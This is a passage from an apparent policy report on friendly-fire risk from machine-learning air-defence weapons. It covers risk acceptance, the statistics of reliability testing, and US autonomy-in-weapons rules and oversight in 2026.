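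The risk level alone would not help the authority much, because it is the same for three designs whose expected attacks differ 180-fold, and it changes with the unit of exposure. Counted per encounter, the designs with 0.01, 0.2 and 1.8 expected attacks per campaign all fall in the Remote range, which gives a Serious risk. The first is just inside that range, at one in a million. If the developer counts by campaign instead, all three are High risk.

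Whether a developer reports the risk per encounter or per campaign can determine who must approve it. At the Arnold complex, a group or division head can approve a Serious risk, but a High risk needs approval from the complex's commander. A developer could therefore get approval from a more junior official by reporting the chance per encounter. The Department of the Air Force's rules for the complex state that a hazard's probability "is without meaning unless it is attached to a specific exposure period". The person approving the risk should see the expected number of friendly-fire attacks per campaign, given as a range if the same fault may affect more than one safeguard.

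For Serious and High risks, a "user representative" must also formally agree. When a weapon enters service, this is a command or agency that represents the weapon's users. The battery's users are the air defenders, but the people at risk of being shot down are aircrew, some from allied countries, like the two killed in the Tornado. The standard doesn't guarantee aircrew a say, so the army should also get the agreement of every air force that flies near the battery.

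The authority should also see how the safeguards affect defense against real threats, because each one will sometimes delay or block a shot at a real cruise missile. If an enemy drone flies close behind a friendly jet, the position block will prevent a shot at either. Safeguards that make the battery nearly useless could still look good in a safety case limited to friendly fire, so testers have to report missed enemies from the same trials.

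Acceptance of a risk should lapse when the basis for it changes. The Arnold rules require annual reviews of High risks and renewed acceptance after modifications. For the battery, the arrival of a new ally at the base, the discovery of a hidden IFF fault or an attack on a friendly aircraft should also prompt a new decision on whether to accept the risk.

### Can a safety case become paperwork?

A safety case can miss a hazard, and people have died as a result. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review for the British government found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the fire hazard, and that those involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

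Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has made the more general criticism that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and may overlook signs that it isn't. A contractor whose payment depends on approval has an even stronger reason to do so.

As a precaution, the developer can state before testing which results would invalidate the case, as in the last column of the evidence table. The army can also pay a separate team to look for ways to make the battery attack friendly forces, and let that team choose its own tests. The Arnold rules require analysts to write so that reviewers with little or no knowledge of the system can understand the possible mishaps, which makes it harder to hide a weak assumption in a long document.

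A safety case doesn't guarantee honesty, and an army that wants the weapon badly enough can ignore a good one. But if the case weren't written down, nobody could check its assumptions. For the battery, a reviewer who read only the calculation that gives 0.2 could ask how an IFF failure affects the operator.

### Does waiting for evidence cost lives?

An army under attack may lose more people by waiting for a weapon than the weapon would kill by mistake. The soldiers killed at Tower 22 had no weapon that could shoot down a drone, and a flawed one might have saved them.

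Suppose 12people at the air base would die in enemy attacks during the campaign without the battery, and the battery would prevent half of those deaths. Keeping it out of service for the whole campaign would then mean six more deaths at the base. If each of the battery's attacks on a friendly aircraft kills a crew of two, it would kill an average of 0.4 friendly aircrew at 0.2 such attacks per campaign, 3.6 at 1.8, and 180 at 90.

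In the first two cases, fielding the battery at once saves more lives than it takes, even though the rate in both is far above the tolerable one. Waiting for a rate of one attack in a million encounters would then be a mistake if it took the whole campaign. The objection is correct that a strict target can lead to deaths, and a commander may have good reason to accept a higher rate in an emergency.

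In the third case, the same decision would be a disaster, and nobody could tell which case applied by looking only at the separate error rates for the model and IFF. The argument for speed therefore depends on evidence about shared faults. Much of that evidence comes from tests that switch IFF off and observe what the model and a few crews do, which might take weeks. A commander in a hurry could reasonably postpone proving a very low rate, but should not skip those tests.

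Friendly fire also does harm beyond the deaths it causes. If a weapon is fielded early and shoots down an ally, commanders may restrict when it can fire, as they did with the Patriot batteries in 2003, and it may end up defending nobody.

The army can also field the battery in stages. At first, it might let the battery fire only during hours when no friendly aircraft are flying, and use the model's labels as advice at other times. This would give the base some protection immediately and let the developer collect data on real friendly flights without putting them at risk. However, someone under pressure might extend the hours before the developer has collected enough evidence. Software that enforces the limit, and requires a senior officer's code to change it, would make that harder to do casually.

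## How much testing would show a low friendly-fire rate?

To support a claim that a weapon attacks fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the friendly aircraft it encounters, a developer needs about 3,000 trials with no such attack. A claim of fewer than 1 in a million needs about 3 million. The arithmetic is the same for any weapon, with or without machine learning. The research on the limits of this arithmetic comes from studies of aircraft software, nuclear safety systems and driverless cars, not weapons.

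### The number of trials

Take the imaginary air-defence battery from the safety case. In each trial, a friendly aircraft flies past, the battery and its crew do everything except launch, and testers record whether they would have fired. If the chance of an attack is *p* in each trial, the chance of *n* trials in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The developer wants enough trials that a weapon with a rate of *p* or worse would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

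*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *n* is about 3/*p*.

If the battery would have fired once in *n* trials, the developer must add the chance of exactly one attack, *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, to the chance of none, where *p* is the chance of an attack in each trial. The total falls to 5% at about 4.7/*p* trials.

| Claimed rate | Trials needed with no attacks | Trials needed with one attack | Average attacks in 10,000 encounters at this rate |
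|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.7 million | 0.01 |

The developer has to choose the number of trials in advance. Suppose a weapon must complete 2,995 trials without a failure to pass, but after one failure the developer extends the test to 4,742 trials and passes the weapon if it doesn't fail again. A weapon with a true friendly-fire rate of 1 in 1,000 then has a nearly 8% chance of passing, up from 5%.

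*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% means an unreliable system would rarely pass the test. It is not the chance that a system that passed is reliable, which also depends on how likely the system was to be reliable before the test.

A weapon can also fail the test when its true friendly-fire rate is lower than claimed. A battery with a true rate of 1 in 2,000, half the claimed rate of 1 in 1,000, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a friendly-fire attack. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%. A developer therefore needs a weapon much better than the claim to be fairly sure of proving it.

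The battery's tolerable rate was one attack on a friendly aircraft in a million encounters, and its campaign had 10,000 encounters. A campaign without such an attack would support only the claim that the rate is below about 1 in 3,300. At that rate, another campaign of the same size would have an average of three attacks.

Some published weapon trials are far smaller. Stark's 2025 drone trials, described earlier, had only four attempts. Even if all four had hit their targets, the results would have supported only a claim that the drones miss less than 53% of the time. Those trials tested whether the drones hit their targets, and showing a low friendly-fire rate takes far more attempts.

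Even a war may provide too little data. With two failures, showing a rate below *p* takes about 6.3/*p* trials. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 sorties in 2003, which supports only a claim that the rate was below about 1 in 6,500. That calculation also assumes the sorties were independent trials with equal risk, which they were not.

### Why 30,000 images are not 30,000 trials

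The formula assumes that trials are independent, so that the result of one does not help predict the next. Suppose testers collect 30,000 images of friendly helicopters, 3,000 from each of ten flights, and the model labels none of them hostile. The images from each flight show the same helicopter in much the same light, so a model that recognises it in one image will probably recognise it in the next. The result therefore does not support a rate of 1 in 10,000, as it would if the images were independent.

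A standard formula from survey statistics roughly estimates the loss. If *N* images come in groups of *m*, and errors in the same group have a correlation of *r*, the images provide about as much evidence as *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. A correlation of only 0.1 reduces the 30,000 images to about 100, enough to support a rate below about 1 in 34. Testers can't measure the correlation from a clean record, because there are no errors to compare. Counting flights instead of images is more cautious, and ten clean flights support only a rate below 26%.

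In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) count each decision by a driverless car's software as a trial, rather than each sensor reading. They accept that successive decisions may still be linked. For the battery, it is safer to count an aircraft's whole pass as one trial, because the model may update its label a hundred times during the pass.

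Failures also tend to come in clusters. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of a driverless car that makes several mistakes in a row after a sudden change in driving conditions. The paper also finds that if an assessor has some doubt that the test results are independent, a very long clean record can eventually lower the confidence the assessor can justify, because the tests may have been too easy or the scoring may have missed failures.

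In a simplified example, a good battery with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each trial has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. A bad battery whose tests cannot reveal its failures will always appear to do so. If the assessor initially thought the good battery was 20 times likelier, 30,000 trials with no recorded failure would make the two equally likely. Testers can reduce this doubt by planting known errors in the records to see whether the scoring catches them, and by varying the trials more.

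### Testing the conditions and the version that will be used

Trials also have to include each condition about as often as it will occur in use. Suppose the battery would attack 1 in 10,000 friendly aircraft in clear weather and 1 in 100 in snow. If testers work only on clear days, it has a 74% chance of completing 2,995 trials without attacking a friendly aircraft, which would support a claimed rate of no more than 1 in 1,000. If a fifth of the encounters in a campaign took place in snow, its overall rate would be about 1 in 480, or 21 attacks per 10,000 encounters. More trials on clear days would not reveal this problem, which is another example of distribution shift.

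The system must also stay the same throughout the test. If testers find a failure and the developers retrain the model, the earlier trials without failures are evidence only about the old version. Salako and Zhao describe a strict rule for nuclear protection systems, under which engineers fix the fault and then begin a new sequence of tests.

Extrapolating from the improvement after each fix does not avoid the need for impractically long testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after one bug fix to under 0.1% after six. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the reliability that a flight-control system needs. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing, even assuming that every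 fix helps.

### The limits of testing

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered software that may fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testing one copy would take more than a million years on average to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies would take 114 years. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) addressed the same problem. The conclusion from this work is that some systems need such high reliability that no practical amount of failure-free testing could demonstrate it without other evidence.

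A clean record can guarantee little about future encounters. Suppose someone starts by treating every possible attack rate for the battery as equally likely. After 10,000 encounters without an attack, that person should think there is about a 50% chance that the next 10,000 will also pass without one.

Testing each safeguard separately appears to reduce the number of trials needed. With no failures, 299 trials support a 1 in 100 error rate for the model, 149 support 1 in 50 for identification friend or foe (IFF), and 29 support 1 in 10 for the operator. Multiplying these rates gives one friendly-fire attack in 50,000 encounters, from fewer than 500 trials. Testing the whole battery to that level would take about 150,000 trials.

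The saving depends entirely on the safeguards failing independently, which Butler and Finelli showed is very hard to establish by testing. Suppose several versions of a program each fail once in 10,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours. Testers would probably see no joint failures in a year of testing, and if they took this as proof of independence, they would calculate a joint failure rate about 300 times too low. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers wrote 27 versions of one program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

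Butler and Finelli did identify an exception, in which even extreme reliability may be testable because a system acts rarely but testers can run each case quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing would take 16 days instead of a million years. The battery's software partly fits this exception, since a computer could replay 3 million recorded encounters at that speed in three and a half days. But someone must first collect 3 million different encounters and establish what each aircraft was.

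Human operators can't work at that speed. If each encounter takes a crew five minutes, 2,995 trials take about 250 hours, which is practical, but three million would take one crew more than 28 years without a break.

### Simulation

Simulation can test a system in encounters that would be too costly or dangerous to fly. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2020 that the driverless-car company Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven more than 20 million on roads. It is hard to know how far simulated results apply to the real system.

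Suppose the battery never attacks a friendly aircraft in 3 million simulated passes. To check the simulator, testers fly 299 of those passes for real and get the same result every time. This supports a claim that simulation and reality disagree in fewer than 1 in 100 passes. But the real battery might attack in every pass where they disagree. From these counts alone, the developer can therefore claim only that the attack rate is below about 1 in 100, which the 299 live trials would have shown without a simulator.

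Developers can justify more trust in a simulator if they understand why it is accurate, for instance because it reproduces measured radar returns from each aircraft at many angles. Reviewers should examine this physical evidence separately from the number of simulated passes. Simulation is more trustworthy for finding failures, because testers can repeat the dangerous pass with a real aircraft and see whether the fault is real.

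### Searching for hard cases

Testers can find faults much faster by staging the conditions where they expect them. Suppose 1 in 500 of the battery's encounters combines snow with a failed IFF reply. Testers stage 1,000 such encounters and find that the battery would have fired in 20 of them, or 2%. This condition then adds 0.02/500, or one attack in 25,000 encounters, to the overall rate. Ordinary trials would take 25,000 encounters on average to produce one such attack.

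The estimate assumes that the combination occurs in 1 encounter in 500. If it occurs in 1 in 50, the battery will attack ten times as many aircraft in those conditions as estimated. The search also provides no rate for conditions nobody thought to test. A search that finds no failures is hard to interpret because, as Salako and Zhao point out, cases that people consider difficult may not be difficult for the software.

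### Evidence from before the test

A developer usually has some evidence about a weapon before the trials begin, and Bayesian methods combine it with the results. But someone could choose starting beliefs that favor the conclusion they want. Conservative Bayesian inference limits this risk by requiring only a few beliefs that assessors can defend, such as 90% confidence that the friendly-fire rate is at most 1 in 10,000. Many full sets of starting beliefs are consistent with those few, and the assessors use the one that gives the least confidence in the weapon after the test.

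With *θ* as the initial confidence that the rate is at most *ε*, *n* clean trials justify at least this much confidence that the rate is below *p*:

*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

For a claim of 1 in 1,000, with *ε* at 1 in 10,000, the number of clean trials needed for 95% confidence varies widely.

| Initial confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean trials needed |
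|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for driverless cars. The usual method requires 275 million miles without a fatal accident to support the claim that a car causes no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers. Starting with 90% confidence that the car was a hundred times safer than human drivers reduced the requirement to 69 million miles, but starting with 10% confidence raised it to 476 million. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also notes that high initial confidence could make the testing feasible.

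The developer needs evidence to justify that 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety equipment that engineers can verify by conventional means, and on the track record of similar systems. In the battery, the fixed rule that blocks launches near reported friendly positions might justify such confidence, but a learned model's good test scores would not be enough. The method also can't support a claim stronger than the initial belief, so a developer who starts with confidence in a rate of 1 in 10,000 can't use it to show a rate of 1 in a million.

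With the same approach, an assessor can count part of an old version's record as evidence for an updated system. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the old version has driven the required 69 million miles without a fatal accident. An assessor who is certain that the update is no worse needs no more miles. One who is 99% sure needs another 19 million, and one who is 80% sure needs about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original requirement because the assessor had strong independent reasons to trust the old version but can judge the new one only by a less certain comparison with it.

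Past tests also count for less when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a driverless car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city with unchanged software. Even with 90% confidence that summer was no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 clean winter trials replaced only about 120 summer ones. An army that tests a battery at a training range and then sends it to a war zone would usually have less reason to be that confident.

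### Silent running

In silent running, the new software receives the same live data as a system already in service and records what it would have done, but it can't fire or advise the crew. If 60 friendly aircraft pass a base each day, a test there will cover 2,995 in about 50 days and 29,956 in 500 days. Reaching 3 million would take 137 years at one base, or nearly 14 years at ten.

An advantage is that the software does not change what happens next. Salako and Muhammad explain that when a car's safety monitor brakes, analysts must reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't. If the monitor doesn't intervene, they can often judge its decision from later events. At an air base, an aircraft that the software labelled hostile may land ten minutes later and prove to be friendly.

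The records must distinguish the types of error. Salako and Muhammad use an invented log of 50,000 decisions with two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the battery had the same log, and the two false alarms were friendly aircraft labelled hostile, the rate of such errors might look like 1 in 25,000. But if only 1,000 of the decisions concerned friendly aircraft, the error rate for those aircraft would be 1 in 500.

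They also found that less detailed records can make software look safer. In one example, an assessor who knew only that one failure had occurred could regain confidence after enough clean decisions. An equally cautious assessor who knew the type of failure could never regain it, because software that met the target might make only the other type, in which case this software had missed the target. Both assessors could regain confidence if they assumed that software meeting the target sometimes makes both types of failure, but they would need evidence for that assumption.

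Silent running doesn't test whether the operator would catch a mistake, since the operator never sees the software's label. It also mostly covers routine flights with working IFF, so developers still need to stage faults and wartime conditions. If few enemy aircraft appear, the records will contain little evidence of how often the software misses threats.

### Making a smaller claim

Limiting the conditions in which a weapon may fire can reduce the number of trials needed more than any of these methods. If an army will accept an average of *A* attacks in *N* friendly encounters, it needs about 3*N*/*A* clean trials. For the battery, *A* is 0.01, so 10,000 encounters would require about 3 million trials. If the battery may fire only while friendly flights are suspended, and perhaps 100 friendly aircraft still pass, it needs about 30,000 trials. With ten such aircraft, it needs about 3,000.

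Limiting the types of aircraft also reduces the number of trials needed. Supporting a rate of 1 in 1,000 separately for each of the battery's twelve listed types would take 35,940 clean trials, while four types would take 11,980.

Strigini (2025) argued in workshop slides that writing out the probabilities can expose a reliability claim as outlandish and show that a more modest one might be provable. An army can make its claim more modest by covering a shorter period. After 10,000 clean encounters, the person who began with no view of the battery could be only 50% confident that the next 10,000 would be clean, but 95% confident about the next 500. Salako and Muhammad describe a method for driverless cars by Bishop and colleagues that applies this principle by limiting early deployment and allowing more use as the clean record grows. For the battery, every extension would depend on the software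 and conditions staying the same, and an attack on a friendly aircraft would end the clean record.

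## Do current rules require that evidence?

Current rules require some of that evidence. The main US policy on autonomy in weapons covers both older automated weapons and machine learning. It requires realistic testing but sets no limit on how often a weapon may attack its own side. The kind of air defence that shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18s is also exempt from the policy's strictest review.

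### Which weapons need senior approval

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons attack only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A weapon sent to look for any tank of a particular model would be autonomous, because that description is too broad to count as a specific group.

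Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. A weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change so much that the old approval no longer covers it.

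Several groups of weapons can skip this review.

| Exempt weapons | Example |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode | A drone that follows a vehicle its operator picked |
| Supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against very fast or massed attacks by objects such as missiles | A ship's automatic missile defence |
| Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels against objects | A gun that protects a drone boat from other drones |
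| Weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects | A jammer |

The imaginary air-defence battery would skip the review because an operator approves each launch. It would probably also skip it in a mode that fired unless somebody vetoed the shot, because it would be defending a base against drones and missiles. This exemption is reasonable because such attacks can leave people too little time to approve each shot. But it depends on what the army intends the weapon to attack, and friendly fire happens when the weapon attacks friendly forces instead.

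Some homing missiles count as semi-autonomous even though they lock on to a target after launch. Their operators rely on tactics to make it likely that only the chosen target will be in the missile's view. A missile that no senior official had reviewed could hit a friendly vehicle that drove into view.

The directive covers recognition software built into a weapon, but it excludes systems that are not weapons, which probably leaves out planning software such as the Maven Smart System.

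Weapons exempt from the senior review must still go through realistic testing. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the directive's testing section.

### What counts as an unintended engagement

One aim of the directive is to minimise "unintended engagements", which it defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The definition does not mention friendly forces, but friendly fire fits it. The captain of the *Gettysburg* meant to shoot at a particular track, which he did not realise was a US jet. The definition covers his mistake only if "intended" refers to what he believed the object was.

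The directive also uses "minimise" in a special sense, to mean reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. The mission is part of the definition because a weapon that never fired would be safe but useless. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, but it makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing the creation of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. A weapon's safety could therefore depend heavily on thresholds set outside the directive.

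### The directive and a safety case

The directive covers most of the subjects in the battery's safety case in some form, but contains little that is specific to friendly forces.

| What a safety case needs | What the directive requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A tolerable friendly-fire rate | Unintended engagements at "acceptable levels" | The rate, and any separate figure for friendly units |
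| An operating envelope | Attacks within the time, area and other limits that commanders intend; otherwise the weapon must stop or get more input | Which friendly forces may be present |
| A search for shared faults | Safety work under MIL-STD-882E and analysis of unexpected behaviour | Proof that the safeguards fail independently |
| Evidence about the model's data | Data sources that relevant staff can audit | Whether the data include every friendly and allied type |
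| Tests with real crews | Realistic operational tests, trained operators and clear feedback on system status | Hidden IFF faults, rare errors and the number of trials |
| An abort that works in time | Clear ways to switch functions off | How long the whole sequence may take |
| New evidence after updates | Retests to confirm that critical safety features have not got worse, and monitoring for changed conditions | Whether crews must repeat their tests each time |
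| Informed acceptance of the risk | Approval by senior officials, unless the weapon is exempt | Any say for the aircrew or allies at risk |

The directive is strongest on updates and displays. Its requirement for "transparent feedback on system status" seems to rule out a display that doesn't show that IFF has failed. That requirement was already in force in December 2024, when the *Gettysburg*'s watch team did not know that IFF had failed. Aegis is decades older than the directive, which may partly explain this, but the case shows that somebody has to check that each ship meets such a requirement.

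The directive reasonably sets no single friendly-fire rate, because it covers everything from small drones to warships, which need different rates. The more serious gap is that it does not require each programme to set its own rate and show how the evidence supports it. A developer could test the model, the IFF equipment and the crew separately, and satisfy the directive's wording on each, without noticing that one fault can defeat all three.

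### Does the 2023 text still apply?

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. The Pentagon appears not to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version.

It may not be the latest version. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without telling the public, and the June memorandum also called for a classified annex within the same 90 days. A developer with access to the department's internal policies would have to check which version applies.

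Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, although a Defense Department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can include a person activating a weapon that then chooses its own targets. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same point about the 2012 version, which does not contain the phrase "human in the loop".

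### Who runs the tests

The main independent check on US weapon tests is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an office Congress created in 1983 to judge weapons separately from the people who develop and buy them. Under the directive, the office oversees standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons and approves the test plans of the largest programmes.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He said some of its functions were redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, warned that the smaller office might be unable to oversee critical programmes. The directive's testing requirements stayed in place after the cut, but fewer people were left to check whether programmes met them.

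*Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (December 2025) reported a GAO finding that the Pentagon's test policies did not fully match good practice, such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly. Early involvement matters for friendly fire because testers can ask what the screen shows when IFF fails while the design can still be changed.

Hegseth ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to senior leaders (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the manager's office recommends where to invest and is designing a buying process that connects troops with manufacturers and emphasises rapid testing and fielding. The same article lists the office as the organisation to watch for development testing, and a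 separate task force for operational testing, training and deployment.

People in that task force could therefore judge the weapons they are about to deploy. This has some precedent, because the armed services have long run their own operational tests while the independent office checked their work. But the arrangement depends on that office having enough staff.

On 30 September, Hegseth announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, to build and supply autonomous systems for all the services. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, he argued that war was changing faster than the process that supports it, and that the United States needed large numbers of cheap weapons as well as expensive ones. The newspaper also reported experts' fears about unchecked AI development and rivalry between countries.

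The team planning the command, called Project Agincourt, promised in October that "evidence will decide outcomes". MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity. These are better guides than manufacturers' claims, but a competition that scores only hits on enemy targets provides no evidence about how often a system hits friendly forces. The team also wants commanders in each region to choose their own mix of systems, so a drone tested over the Pacific might need new evidence before it flies near allied tanks in Europe.

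The command's authority over testing is still unclear. A Senate committee's defence bill would create a similar command with its own authority to run operational tests. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the planners want the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, and that Hegseth can delegate existing powers to it if Congress does not pass a law. Support in Congress looked uncertain in December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

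The June memorandum could strengthen testing. It gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI. It requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and defines robustness as maintaining performance outside the intended operating conditions. If the new methods apply that definition to identification, testers would have to check how a model treats friendly vehicles it was never trained on. The memorandum allows some of the methods to remain classified, so outsiders may not learn whether the methods apply the definition this way.

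Another new rule covers AI that writes code. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a person has had to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions since 8 September. That review could catch an error in the software that matches IFF replies to tracks, but the rule does not require a test of a model that recognises targets.

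### Faster approval

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published in October 2026, describes the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy as an attempt to put speed first. In a speech at SpaceX that month, Hegseth said that moving too slowly was a greater risk to national security than "imperfect alignment", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). He described military AI as a race. Researchers and international organisations have long argued for putting safety before speed, because unpredictable weapons could endanger soldiers as well as civilians. A strategy like this can affect safety without changing any test, because officials choosing between a longer trial and an earlier delivery know which their superiors prefer.

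Commentators disagree about whether the June memorandum continued in the same direction. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) read it as a shift from cautious governance to fast adoption, and EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) criticised it for giving civil liberties only nominal support. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) instead read it as part of a more cautious stance by an administration that had earlier placed few restrictions on AI companies. The text supports both readings, because it criticises "undue bureaucracy" but also requires testing and verification. The effect on friendly-fire risk will depend mostly on the updated directive and the new test methods.

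Under the memorandum, no company may have the ability to disable an AI system that troops depend on, or to change it significantly without the government's approval. The official reason is that such tools must not fail during a war, and the clause followed the dispute with Anthropic earlier in the year. A developer that discovers its model mislabels an ally's helicopters therefore cannot switch the model off. It has to persuade an official to act, so the Pentagon needs someone who can make that decision within hours.

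The most direct change to approval affects counter-drone weapons. In a memorandum dated 5 November, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that legal reviews of the equipment now go to the Pentagon's lawyers through the task force's legal adviser. The corrected version of the guidance dropped a sentence about a deputy general counsel helping to coordinate reviews before fielding.

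Hegseth wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a task force spokesperson had said the task force would not accept slow bureaucracy in the face of a fast-moving threat. The argument for speed has some force, as the deaths at Tower 22 showed.

The policy's weakness is that it counts only one kind of mistake. An official who delays a weapon for a week to test it with a broken IFF must report the delay as a risk. The published account includes no similar requirement for an official who approves a weapon too early and exposes friendly helicopters to it. Officials who see only the risk of delay will tend to approve weapons too soon. Recording both risks, with an estimate of how many friendly aircraft fly nearby, would let commanders compare them.

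### Who is responsible

The targeting doctrine of April 2026 says that a person currently initiates actions, but it anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that fast warfare and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". The document is unclassified but not public. Bloomberg reviewed it in an article carried by NDTV.

This vision appears in a chapter on the future, so it does not by itself approve any weapon or change any test. But if the Pentagon acted on it, operators would veto attacks instead of approving them. Patriot's history suggests that people do this badly, and the doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. It also calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

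A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision drew on several years of exercises, wargames and other lessons. Asked about the article, a Pentagon official said that a person is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. The official was describing current practice, not the future practice that the controversial chapter covers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant" and wants them banned. The doctrine's new material on preventing harm concerns civilians, and the article mentions nothing similar for friendly troops.

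Under the doctrine, commanders remain responsible whatever tools they use. The official who spoke to NOTUS likewise said that the operator and the chain of command are responsible, not the software. People should be responsible, because software cannot be held accountable for a death, but this approach could leave a captain to take the blame for a fault that the developer knew about and the crew did not. A fair rule would also hold responsible whoever approved the weapon on weak evidence.

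Congress may put some of this into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that a Senate committee approved rules in June that emphasise human judgment and responsibility, while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The rules largely follow a proposal from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill text (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026) would require personnel to monitor AI-enabled autonomous weapons consistently after deployment. A law would be harder to change than the directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite alone. Neither the committee's rules, as Liang describes them, nor the monitoring clause sets a friendly-fire rate.

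### Do programmes follow the rules they have?

GAO's October audit suggests compliance is uneven. Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's Responsible AI strategy, a 2022 plan for making AI lawful and trustworthy. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were unfinished in April 2026. The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February, and the council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, had kept the division from organising meetings.

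GAO also surveyed officials from 10 of the department's 378 reported AI projects, including some for recognising targets. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Four said their requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

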